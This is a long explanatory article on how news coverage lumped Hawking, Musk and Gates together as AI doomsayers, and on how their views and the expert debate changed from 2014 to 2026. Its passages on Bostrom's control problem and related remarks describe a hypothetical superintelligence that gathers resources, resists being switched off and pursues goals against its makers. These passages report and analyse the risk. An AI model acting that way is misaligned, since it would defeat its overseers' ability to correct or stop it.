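# How the press came to group Hawking, Musk and Gates as AI doomsayers in 2015

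## What each man said and how news reports joined the three

Between October 2014 and January 2015, three famous men said in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke first, in October. The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates in January. Each was answering a question, on a separate occasion. Within a day of Gates's answer, news outlets were writing about the three as a group, and some were still doing so years later.

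All three men feared superintelligence, a machine intelligence, not yet in existence, that would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. The main book on the subject, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out in 2014. Bostrom argues, roughly, that a machine as good as people at designing machines could improve itself, perhaps very fast. Its intelligence would not give it humane goals, and almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. People would therefore have to work out how to keep such a machine doing what they intend, which Bostrom calls the control problem, before they built one. He counts failure as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

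The book became a surprise bestseller, and the paperback carried recommendations from Gates and Musk, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a newspaper interview with Bostrom. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge noted at the time that Musk's tweet about the book had made headlines some time before his October 2014 remark. Musk was already on the centre's advisory board.

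### Musk at MIT, October 2014

Musk spoke on 24 October 2014 at a symposium for the centenary of the aerospace department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether he thought it was anywhere near ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* includes a transcript of the exchange. Musk said that people should be very careful with AI. "If I had to guess at what our biggest existential threat is," he said, "it's probably that." He was "increasingly inclined to think" that regulators should oversee the field, perhaps nationally and internationally, to make sure nobody did anything very foolish.

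Musk then said the line most people remember, that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and told the story of the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure he can control it. When a follow-up question mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he replied that HAL would be a puppy dog by comparison.

Musk qualified his guess with "probably" and only tentatively suggested regulation. Reporters understandably led with the demon. For Time, Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, opened by saying that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms". Kedmey mentioned regulation near the end, where he presented Musk's "inclined to think" as a call for an international framework. ITPro's headline, *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'*, replaced "demon" with "devil", though the article used the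 right word.

The Daily Dot also opened its story about Musk with Hawking, whose newspaper essay on the dangers of AI had caused a stir that spring. The story paired the two men before Hawking gave the interview that most people now remember, and such pairings soon became routine.

### Hawking and the BBC, December 2014

That interview appeared on 2 December 2014. Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and Intel had just built him a new system. Engineers from Swiftkey, a company that made a smartphone keyboard, had helped with software that learned his habits and suggested the next word, which was a basic form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he gave his warning in response to a question about the new system.

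Hawking began by saying that the primitive AI people already had was very useful. He then made the statement that was reported around the world: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." By "full" AI he meant something that could match or surpass people. His reasoning was close to Bostrom's. He said such a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

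The BBC paraphrased Hawking's praise for AI and quoted a dissenter, Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". But its opening sentence had Hawking saying that efforts to create thinking machines "pose a threat to our very existence", whereas he had used the word "could".

Further down, the BBC wrote that Hawking was not alone, and cited Musk's warning that AI is "our biggest existential threat". Musk did use those words, but the BBC left out his "probably" and the fact that he was guessing. This is the first clear link between the two men in the record.

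Other outlets made the same link within days. Gizmodo ended a one-paragraph item on the interview by noting that Hawking "joins Elon Musk and others in this assessment." Zipkin wrote in Entrepreneur that Musk had "good company". Hawking gave the Financial Times a similar warning. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, reposted a version of the newspaper's report, *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, in which his predictions "join" those of several Silicon Valley tycoons. News reports were already using "join" in this way almost two months before Gates gave them a reason to apply it to him.

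### The January 2015 open letter

In between, on 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI that Hawking and Musk both signed. The institute is a volunteer organisation that works on existential risks, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark is one of its founders. (Its page for the letter now gives an October date, but Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.) The letter came out of a private conference where AI researchers met lawyers, economists and risk specialists, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed at launch, including all three co-founders of Google's AI company DeepMind, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

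The open letter on the Future of Life Institute's page *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a mild warning. The signatories recommend more research into making AI systems "robust and beneficial". They call the potential benefits huge and suggest that ending disease and poverty is not unthinkable. The body of the letter does not contain the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence", and the closest it comes to alarm is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls". An attached document on research priorities goes further and covers loss of control over AI, along with self-driving cars and AI's effect on jobs.

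Live Science headlined its article on the letter *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*. The article is more balanced than its headline and quotes the letter at some length on AI's benefits. But it leads with Hawking and Musk, and later repeats their earlier remarks about "the end of the human race" and the "biggest existential threat", which are much darker than the letter's request for research funding. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* also puts Hawking and Musk first, although it notes that the signatories did not want a ban.

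Some coverage of the letter was measured. The news agency AFP published a sober account, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), and CIO Australia used the calm headline *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. A journalist who posted on the forum Slashdot as malachiorion (2015) therefore went too far in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* by accusing tech reporters of getting the letter wrong "on purpose". Even the measured reports, however, put Hawking and Musk at or near the front of their lists of signatories. Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, a carmaker, had become the public face of a letter signed mostly by AI researchers. Musk reinforced the link that month by pledging $10 million to the institute for research grants.

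### Gates on Reddit, January 2015

On Wednesday 28 January 2015, Gates held an "Ask Me Anything" session, or AMA, on the website Reddit, where any user can post a question. The Independent noted that it was his third. He was there mainly to discuss his foundation's annual letter. 5G Technology World counted 14,569 comments, on subjects that included drinking water made from sewage.

A user called beastcoin asked Gates, "How much of an existential threat do you think machine superintelligence will be"? The user also asked whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people, but Gates did not answer that part. The next day Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* printed the question and the reply in full.

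In his five-sentence reply, Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He said machines would first do a lot of jobs for people without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well." A few decades after that, he thought, the intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern." He finished by saying that he agreed with "Elon Musk and some others on this" and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

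"Existential threat" was beastcoin's phrase. Gates did not repeat it or say how much of a threat he saw. He named Musk, whom the question had not mentioned, but not Hawking. He had told an interviewer much the same a week before. In the same session he talked happily about a Microsoft project for a software assistant that would remember everything for its user, and said that if Microsoft had not worked out he would probably be an AI researcher.

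News reports had grouped the three men within hours. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, published the same day, began with Musk and Hawking and described Gates as "getting into the mix". The full Quartz headline ended with the words "is scary". Crowe (2015) wrote in *Bill Gates*, for The Robot Report, that Gates agreed with Musk and Hawking, and Scripps News' *Now Bill Gates Is 'Concerned' About Artificial Intelligence* said he had joined a "list of tech moguls". By the end of the week, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) was mocking the three together, welcoming Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and calling the trio a "dream team" for robo-phobics.

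Gates himself drew the link to Musk, but reporters inferred the link to Hawking. The inference is fair, since Gates's phrase "some others" could easily include him. The press was not alone in talking this way. When Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak voiced similar worries in March, Future of Life Institute co-founder Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Wozniak concerned about AI* that he had "joined the growing group of tech pioneers", and named Gates as the most recent member before him.

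### What the headlines left out

Almost every report of the AMA reprinted most of Gates's answer, but the distortions came in the headlines and opening lines. The first sentence of The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) turned superintelligence into "super robots" that might threaten mankind. The headline of The Week's *Bill Gates* had him calling AI "a threat to humans" in the present tense and left out his "few decades". TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk Warned That Humanity ‘Should Be Concerned’ About This* (2015) reported that Gates "said he was frightened", though he had not said so. Scripps News began its story by calling Gates scared, then conceded in the next line that "the word he used was concerned".

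Despite its headline, TechRadar's *Scared of robots* noted that Gates had taken "a somewhat more measured stance than Hawking". The headline of Silicon UK's *Bill Gates* described him as "A Bit Nervous" about AI. Those words are not in his answer and are, if anything, milder than what he wrote.

Later coverage exaggerated Musk's and Hawking's opposition to AI. Trusted Reviews' report on the AMA, *Bill Gates ‘concerned’ about artificial intelligence*, called Musk "a militant and vocal opponent of advanced AI technology" and counted Hawking as another thinker "set against AI". But Musk had invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain, and had said that AI could relieve people of drudgery. Hawking was giving interviews through a machine that used AI to predict his next word.

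At a conference in London in May 2015, Hawking predicted that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years and said that "we need to make sure the computers have goals aligned with ours". Silicon UK reported this under the headline *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* (2015), which turned his deadline for aligning computers' goals into a date for a robot takeover.

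### Errors that repetition produced

Dropping a qualifier changes the emphasis of a statement, but some reports were factually wrong. Most of these errors attributed to one of the three men something another had said or done.

The plainest example is in Latin Post's *Microsoft Founder Bill Gates Calls Artificial Intelligence One of Our Biggest Threats* (2015). Its quotation from the AMA begins with Gates's own words but continues, inside the same quotation marks, with Musk's advice at MIT to be very careful about AI and his guess that it is our biggest existential threat. The headline is based on Musk's words. The writer had a slightly garbled transcription of them, with a stray "like" ("If I were to guess like what") that also appears in *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, an October report reposted by the Oxford Martin School. The quotation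 also omits two sentences that Gates did write, one in which he expected good results from early AI and one in which he agreed with Musk.

Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans* misquoted Gates as "super concerned about artificial intelligence", when he had said he was "concerned about super intelligence". The misquotation made him sound more worried, and about AI in general rather than superintelligence.

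At the end of 2015, Gizmodo Australia stated that Gates, Hawking and Musk had all signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The claim appeared in an article on the nominations for the Luddite Award, a think tank's mock prize for enemies of innovation. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Hawking, Musk, Wozniak and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, but not Gates. The list also includes several doctoral students, so the institute is unlikely to have left out the richest man in the world if he had signed. The early reports that name the signatories do not mention him either.

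Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* made a subtler version of this mistake by saying that all three "were responding to an initiative" by Tegmark. Hawking and Musk did advise Tegmark's institute, and Hawking had written his spring essay with Tegmark. But the article's Hawking quotation comes from the BBC interview, where he was asked about his speech software. Musk was answering an audience member at MIT, and Gates was answering the Reddit user beastcoin.

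The errors are most concentrated in *Brace yourself, humanity!* (Symons, 2015), a May 2015 article for the bioethics site BioEdge. Symons called Gates the chief executive of Microsoft, a job he had left in 2000. He also attributed a single quotation to all three men, a warning against AI with "interests that conflict with that of homo sapiens", but none of them used those words in the remarks that led to their being grouped together. Symons wrote that all three thought regulatory oversight crucial, but only Musk mentioned regulation in those remarks, and he was only inclined to think it a good idea.

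Gates did discuss regulation the following year, in an AMA on 8 March 2016, and this time Hawking was mentioned. A user told him that Musk, Hawking and others wanted to regulate AI before it was too late, and asked for his view. Gates replied that he had not seen "any concrete proposal" for how to do it, but he thought the idea worth discussing because he shared "the view of Musk and Hawking" that there is danger "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence" (Gates, 2016, *I'm Bill Gates, co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*).

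Hutt (2016) reported the exchange on the World Economic Forum's website in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, whose headline continued "I agree with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about artificial intelligence". The headline has some basis, since Gates did name both men. But he did so only after the user had mentioned them, and he agreed with them on one point, about a few people holding too much power. Hutt also reworded the user's question to ask about an "existential threat". The user had asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines, which is close, but the famous phrase came from the earlier coverage. By November 2017, the World Economic Forum (2017) had published an article describing both Musk and Gates as seeing AI as a possible cause of humanity's demise.

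## Where the three agreed and where they differed, 2014 to 2026

The best evidence that the three men formed a bloc is an interview Gates gave to Medium on 21 January 2015, a week before his AMA. The journalist Steven Levy asked him whether AI threatened society or even humanity's survival. Gates called it "definitely important to worry about" and said Levy could put him "more in the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than in Google's. Levy's question had not mentioned Musk. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in a well-known 2000 essay for giving up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

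In the same answer, though, Gates said he was "certainly not in the camp" that wanted to stop or slow AI. So he allied himself with Joy while rejecting Joy's main proposal, an oddity that a commenter on the forum LessWrong noticed.

Gates also told Levy that AI posed two distinct threats. One was that it would replace workers fast enough to upset the job market. He did not expect this to be dramatic within ten years, but thought it could be within 20 to 30. The other, further off, was "strong AI" that controls resources and has goals that conflict with people's. Only this second threat, the control problem, made the news when he returned to the subject on Reddit.

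Gates moved even closer to Musk's view two months later, when he said in a joint interview at the Boao Forum, a conference in China, that he agreed with Musk. He also recommended Bostrom's book and praised Musk's funding of safety research. If any of the men formed a bloc, it was Gates and Musk at this point. Hawking was not at the interview, and Gates had not yet mentioned him.

The table compares the three men's positions in 2014 and 2015.

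| | Hawking | Musk | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger he meant | A machine that redesigns itself and has goals unlike ours | Much the same | Job losses, then much the same |
| How soon | Perhaps within 100 years | Five to ten years | Job losses in 20 to 30 years, superintelligence some decades away |
| What he wanted done | Research on making AI beneficial | Research, and perhaps regulation | Study, but no slowdown |
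| His own part in AI | Adviser to institutes that study the risk | Investor in AI companies, funder of safety research | Adviser to Microsoft, which was building AI |

Readers of the 2015 coverage would have learned that all three men worried about the long-range danger, but not much else in the table. The three differed most on timing. In November 2014 Musk posted a comment on the website Edge, soon deleted, in which he put the risk of something "seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. Hawking was thinking of a problem within a century. People with such different timelines can sign the same letter, but they will want quite different things from a government.

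### Hawking's answer to the headlines

Hawking held his own AMA about the January open letter later in 2015, and used it to complain about the press. *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything* (Darrow, 2015) announced it in Fortune in July. Because Hawking wrote slowly, the moderators collected questions first and he chose which to answer.

The answers appeared on 8 October. A teacher of AI had told Hawking that the media often presented his and Musk's views as a belief in "evil AI", and that students kept bringing this up in class. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent machine would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He compared people in that position to ants whose anthill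 is flooded for a hydroelectric project by an engineer who has nothing against ants.

This summarizes Bostrom's argument, and it is just as frightening as the headlines. Hawking was correcting their explanation of why AI is dangerous without disputing how great the danger is.

He was also less sure about dates than he had been in London that May. He wrote that researchers did not agree on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to know. He wanted safety research to start at once because it might take decades. Asked about unemployment, he answered that the outcome depended on how people shared the wealth that machines produced, and that the trend so far was towards greater inequality. Gates centred an essay on that worry 11 years later.

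In October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute for research on AI's effects. He said powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. He said it could help end disease and poverty, but could also bring autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and machines with a will that conflicts with ours. His 2014 line about the end of the human race covered only the danger. He never called for a halt to AI research before his death in March 2018.

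### Musk starts building

Of the three, Musk did the most about AI, and his record fits the doomsayer label least. The Future of Life Institute began spending his $10 million in July 2015, when it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Some of that $7 million came from the Open Philanthropy Project. The projects included work on getting AI systems to learn what people value and on keeping those systems under human control.

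In December 2015 Musk and the investor Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with the two of them as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from several backers. It planned to develop advanced AI itself and to share its work widely. Musk told Levy, the journalist who had interviewed Gates in January, that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give as many people as possible access to it. That is a reasonable answer to the danger that a company or government will hoard AI's power. But it does nothing about the danger Musk had described at MIT, an AI that its makers cannot control, because such an AI would be no safer if more people had access to it.

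Musk kept warning about AI while helping to build it. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and that regulators should not wait for a disaster before acting. This was much firmer than his "inclined to think" of 2014. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

In March 2023 Musk was an early signatory of another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked laboratories to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Earlier that month he had registered his own AI company, xAI, which released a chatbot, Grok, that November.

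In March 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent, and added that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. At the launch of a new version of Grok in July 2025, he said AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it did not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Judging by what he says, Musk still believes in the danger, but he seems to have concluded some time ago that somebody will build AI anyway and that he should be the one to do it.

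### Gates and Musk disagree, 2017 to 2023

Gates publicly sided with Musk on AI in 2015, but in September 2017 he told WSJ. Magazine that the two of them disagreed about it. He said the control problem that worried Musk was not imminent, and that people should not panic about it but should not ignore it either.

Gates had already put superintelligence decades away in 2015, so this was not a change of mind. But Musk had become more outspoken, and Gates had perhaps become less patient with being counted as his supporter.

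Gates and Musk clashed more openly in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later left it. Gates had worked with the company since 2016, according to Fortune (2023), and Microsoft had put $13 billion into it. In March, Gates published an enthusiastic essay on AI. He wrote that a machine might one day decide people were a threat, but that recent progress had not made this problem more urgent. Musk replied that he remembered their early meetings and that Gates's understanding of AI "was limited. Still is", Fortune reported.

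Gates did not sign the pause letter. He told Reuters in April that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and that it would be better to identify the tricky areas. In July he wrote another essay. Its best-known line, which opened the Time report *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023), was that AI's future would be neither as grim as the pessimists feared nor as rosy as the optimists hoped. Gates compared AI to cars, which governments had made safer with speed limits and licences rather than banned.

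Fortune described Gates in this essay as "dismissing fears the technology could destroy humanity". Only six weeks earlier, he had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the July essay he left superintelligence as a question for later and wrote mostly about nearer problems such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He could do that and still take the later question seriously. In 2015 reporters had portrayed him as a doomsayer based on five sentences, and some were now just as careless in portraying him as a sceptic.

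### What Gates wrote in August 2026

Gates became much more worried about AI's near-term risks in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote in a January letter that the chance of a non-government group using open-source AI to design a bioweapon was now "an even greater risk" than a natural pandemic. On 26 August, he published a nearly 6,000-word essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), and gave a round of interviews. He wrote that dealing with AI's effects should be the world's top priority and that there was no plan for it.

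*Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) lists the essay's main dangers. The first is that many jobs will disappear for good, beginning with office work such as customer support and paralegal research. Gates also expects robots to compete for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade. The second danger is that AI will help criminals commit fraud, attack computer systems and design new diseases. The third is that AI companions could stunt children's development, because a companion that never gets annoyed doesn't teach a child how to get on with people.

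Gates's essay also raises the danger of superintelligence turning on its makers, in the section on crime, under the heading that AI "will empower people (and perhaps AIs) to do more harm." In an abridged version reposted as *Guest essay*, Gates writes that the power to harm people with AI will eventually not be limited to people or institutions, and that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend." The point is easy to miss, and Pringle's list omits it. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio published long extracts as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), which keep the heading's mention of AIs but omit the passage about systems acting in unintended ways. In 2015 the press reported Gates's fear of superintelligence and mostly skipped his worry about jobs, while some of the 2026 coverage did the reverse.

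He was much more direct in the interviews. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reported that Gates used to see losing control of AI as a worry for "many years from now" but was no longer convinced of that. He cited a podcast in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, had said that advanced models could end up working against their creators. He also said the industry was crossing every threshold it had once called dangerous, and he included loss of control among them. In *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026), he described control, along with cyber, biological and social risks, as flashing "either yellow or red".

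Personal experience was part of the reason. Gates had been writing software since he was a teenager. In *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a New York Times interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, he said that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was in a meaningful sense better at programming than he was.

### A slowdown, and other remedies

Gates has reversed himself on slowing AI down. In 2015 he opposed a slowdown in principle, but by 2026 he objected only that it was not achievable. He wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to do it globally, Good Morning America reported, but he did not expect one because geopolitical and economic pressures were too strong.

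His proposals mostly address problems of the next few years. He wants new national bodies to coordinate AI policy, and an international one that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties. He would tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies bill for, so that employers have less reason to replace people. He would also set some work aside for humans even where machines could do it, an idea he calls "Human Reserved". His example is telling a patient that a disease is incurable.

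Gates also wants governments to require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, including free ones. Under the US government's own scheme, companies can choose whether to submit models for testing before release. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he told GeekWire. He is now asking for far more regulation than he did in 2015, and more than Musk suggested at MIT.

This partly bears out the old label. "Doomsayer" fits Gates better in 2026 than it did in 2015. He told Fried that on the present course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome", and he has moved towards Musk's old view of the control problem, or at least of its timing. But the label was about superintelligence, which is still not his main worry. In a television interview in September, he said that losing control of AI was not the urgent risk (Tilo, 2026, *Bill Gates calls for government safeguards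 on AI development*). He saw bad actors with AI tools as the more present danger (Chen, 2026, *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*). Two days later, he said in another interview that AI had passed the danger thresholds for cyberattacks and bioweapons early in the year (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). If he is right, Musk's deleted forecast of ten years at most was wrong by little more than a year, although Musk was probably thinking of a different danger.

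Gates has been fairly consistent about jobs. He told Levy in 2015 that the problem would not be dramatic for ten years. In 2026 he told the interviewer whom Constantin quoted that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, but that he did not expect this to last.

The press also still describes Gates as joining others. Reuters headlined a 2026 story *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, and CTV News predicted pushback from people who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. This time, though, the New York Times compared his concerns with those of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Gates mentioned Musk in the GeekWire interview, saying that the heads of the AI companies were all privately worried, or at least all the ones he knew, "which is basically everybody but Elon."

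## The dispute over their expertise and the Luddite Award

Much of the argument in 2015 was about who the three men were rather than what they had said. People who shared their worry reasoned that a great physicist and two of the most successful technologists alive probably had good reason to be afraid. Critics answered that none of the three did AI research, so nobody needed to take their worry seriously.

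In 2015, The Economist's *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* granted that people have always dreaded their own creations, but argued that the dread had "taken on new weight" because Hawking, Musk and Gates, who were "hardly Luddites", now voiced it. It also cited in support the vast sums that Google and Microsoft were putting into AI.

The three names got people to listen to warnings about AI. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015), the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that people used to tell him to come back when somebody besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, he could name such people. But a speaker's intelligence is only a reason to listen to an argument. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) noted that "very smart people can also be very wrong", but it then blamed the fear on paranoia and evolved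 psychology, which is also an argument about the people rather than the danger.

### The researchers who were not worried

In the same January 2015 article that mocked the three men, Popular Science argued for ignoring them. Its writer had asked several people who worked on machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, about superintelligence. He reported that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about it sneaking up on them. He asked why "random, unsupported comments from anyone—yes, even Bill Gates" should convince people otherwise.

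The writer's best evidence came from Vicarious, an AI company in which Musk had invested. Musk had written that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken "great steps to ensure safety". The writer asked a co-founder of Vicarious what the company was doing to guard against superintelligence, and concluded from the answer that the subject was "simply not on their radar". This weakens Musk's claim about the industry, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the danger is real, since a company that had never considered a risk would give the same answer either way.

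Popular Science returned to the subject in March with *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. This time it said that even Musk and Hawking "don't necessarily have a solid understanding" of AI research, and had picked up their assumptions from science fiction. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, stressed how hard it would be to build even human-level AI.

The same article quoted Yoshua Bengio, who headed a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal. He was a pioneer of deep learning, the method that today's leading AI systems use. Bengio said that people in his field did worry, but about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it might confuse the public and put off investors and students. He also feared that "crazy people" who believed the claims might attack researchers.

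That month, Fortune published *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), which quoted five people who offered reassurance. Asked about the idea that people would lose control of some kinds of AI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried about automated traders crashing the economy, but thought it "simply not realistic" that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded a machine-intelligence company, said there was no existential threat and that people could "easily change direction" if one appeared.

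Sherman's other two experts were an economist and an ethicist, who talked about jobs and about responsibility for armed drones. If Hawking's opinion did not count because he was not an AI researcher, theirs should not have counted either.

Hawkins's remark is closest to the real disagreement, since Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to resist any change of direction. Someone who expects plenty of warning and an easy correction can reasonably leave the problem for later, but not someone who expects to get only one try.

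### Replies to the expertise objection

The simplest reply was that many AI researchers were concerned too. Many of them, including Horvitz, had signed the January 2015 open letter. Horvitz evidently saw no conflict between asking for safety research and expecting things to turn out well.

Alexander wrote his post because articles on the subject kept quoting the same few sceptics. In one of these articles, the writer Ramez Naam said of Musk, Hawking and Gates that "none of them are AI researchers" and asked what actual researchers thought. Alexander answered with his own list of researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error.

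Alexander's list disproves the claim that no real expert took superintelligence seriously, but it cannot show how common such views were, because he chose people for holding them. Some of them were not alarmed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to replace humanity and welcomed the prospect. Alexander doubted that the two sides disagreed much, because he and the leaders of the AI risk movement accepted the two points that sceptics kept making, that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning research would be foolish.

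The argument was already decades old when the three men made it. Alexander quoted Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, who wrote that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". In the 1960s I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Hawking's answer to the BBC restated Good's idea in a few sentences. A critic who showed that Hawking knew nothing about programming would still have had to answer Good's argument.

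The argument did not depend on superintelligence being close, either. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. It still argued for starting safety research because the work could take decades, a reason Hawking later gave in his AMA.

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, recommended Alexander's post to the institute's readers. Krakovna (2015) complained in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates. The complaint was fair, although her institute had gained a good deal from two of them.

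### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with numbers. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour it gives for long and significant work in the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from the 80 who replied:

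| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

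The same magazine ran a reply by Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had only asked experts when they expected superintelligence, and had inferred from their answers whether they saw it as a threat. Russell, one of the best-known worriers in the field, had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni's reasoning counted him as unworried. They added that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

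Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about the threat. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence than Etzioni's on the point in dispute, but the figure combines ordinary bad outcomes with catastrophes, and researchers who took the subject seriously may have been more likely to reply.

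Dafoe and Russell also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The case shows that a leading expert's confidence that something is impossible is not a reliable safeguard, although one case cannot show that experts are usually wrong about this.

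In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that "time will tell" on the other points.

### Bengio changes his mind

Neither of the group's arguments could have settled the question, because experts who know the same facts disagree enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that, at the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Building AI systems teaches researchers a lot about what those systems can do now, but the dispute is mostly about machines that nobody has built and whether companies and governments would handle them sensibly. Bengio himself wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI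 Risks* (2023) that judging the danger takes a background in several fields besides AI.

By then he had changed sides. That summer he explained why in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of his career he had thought human-level AI plausible but "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the control problem and understood the argument, but it did not change what he worked on.

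When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably mainly because of more computing power and more or better training rather than any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He had also concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

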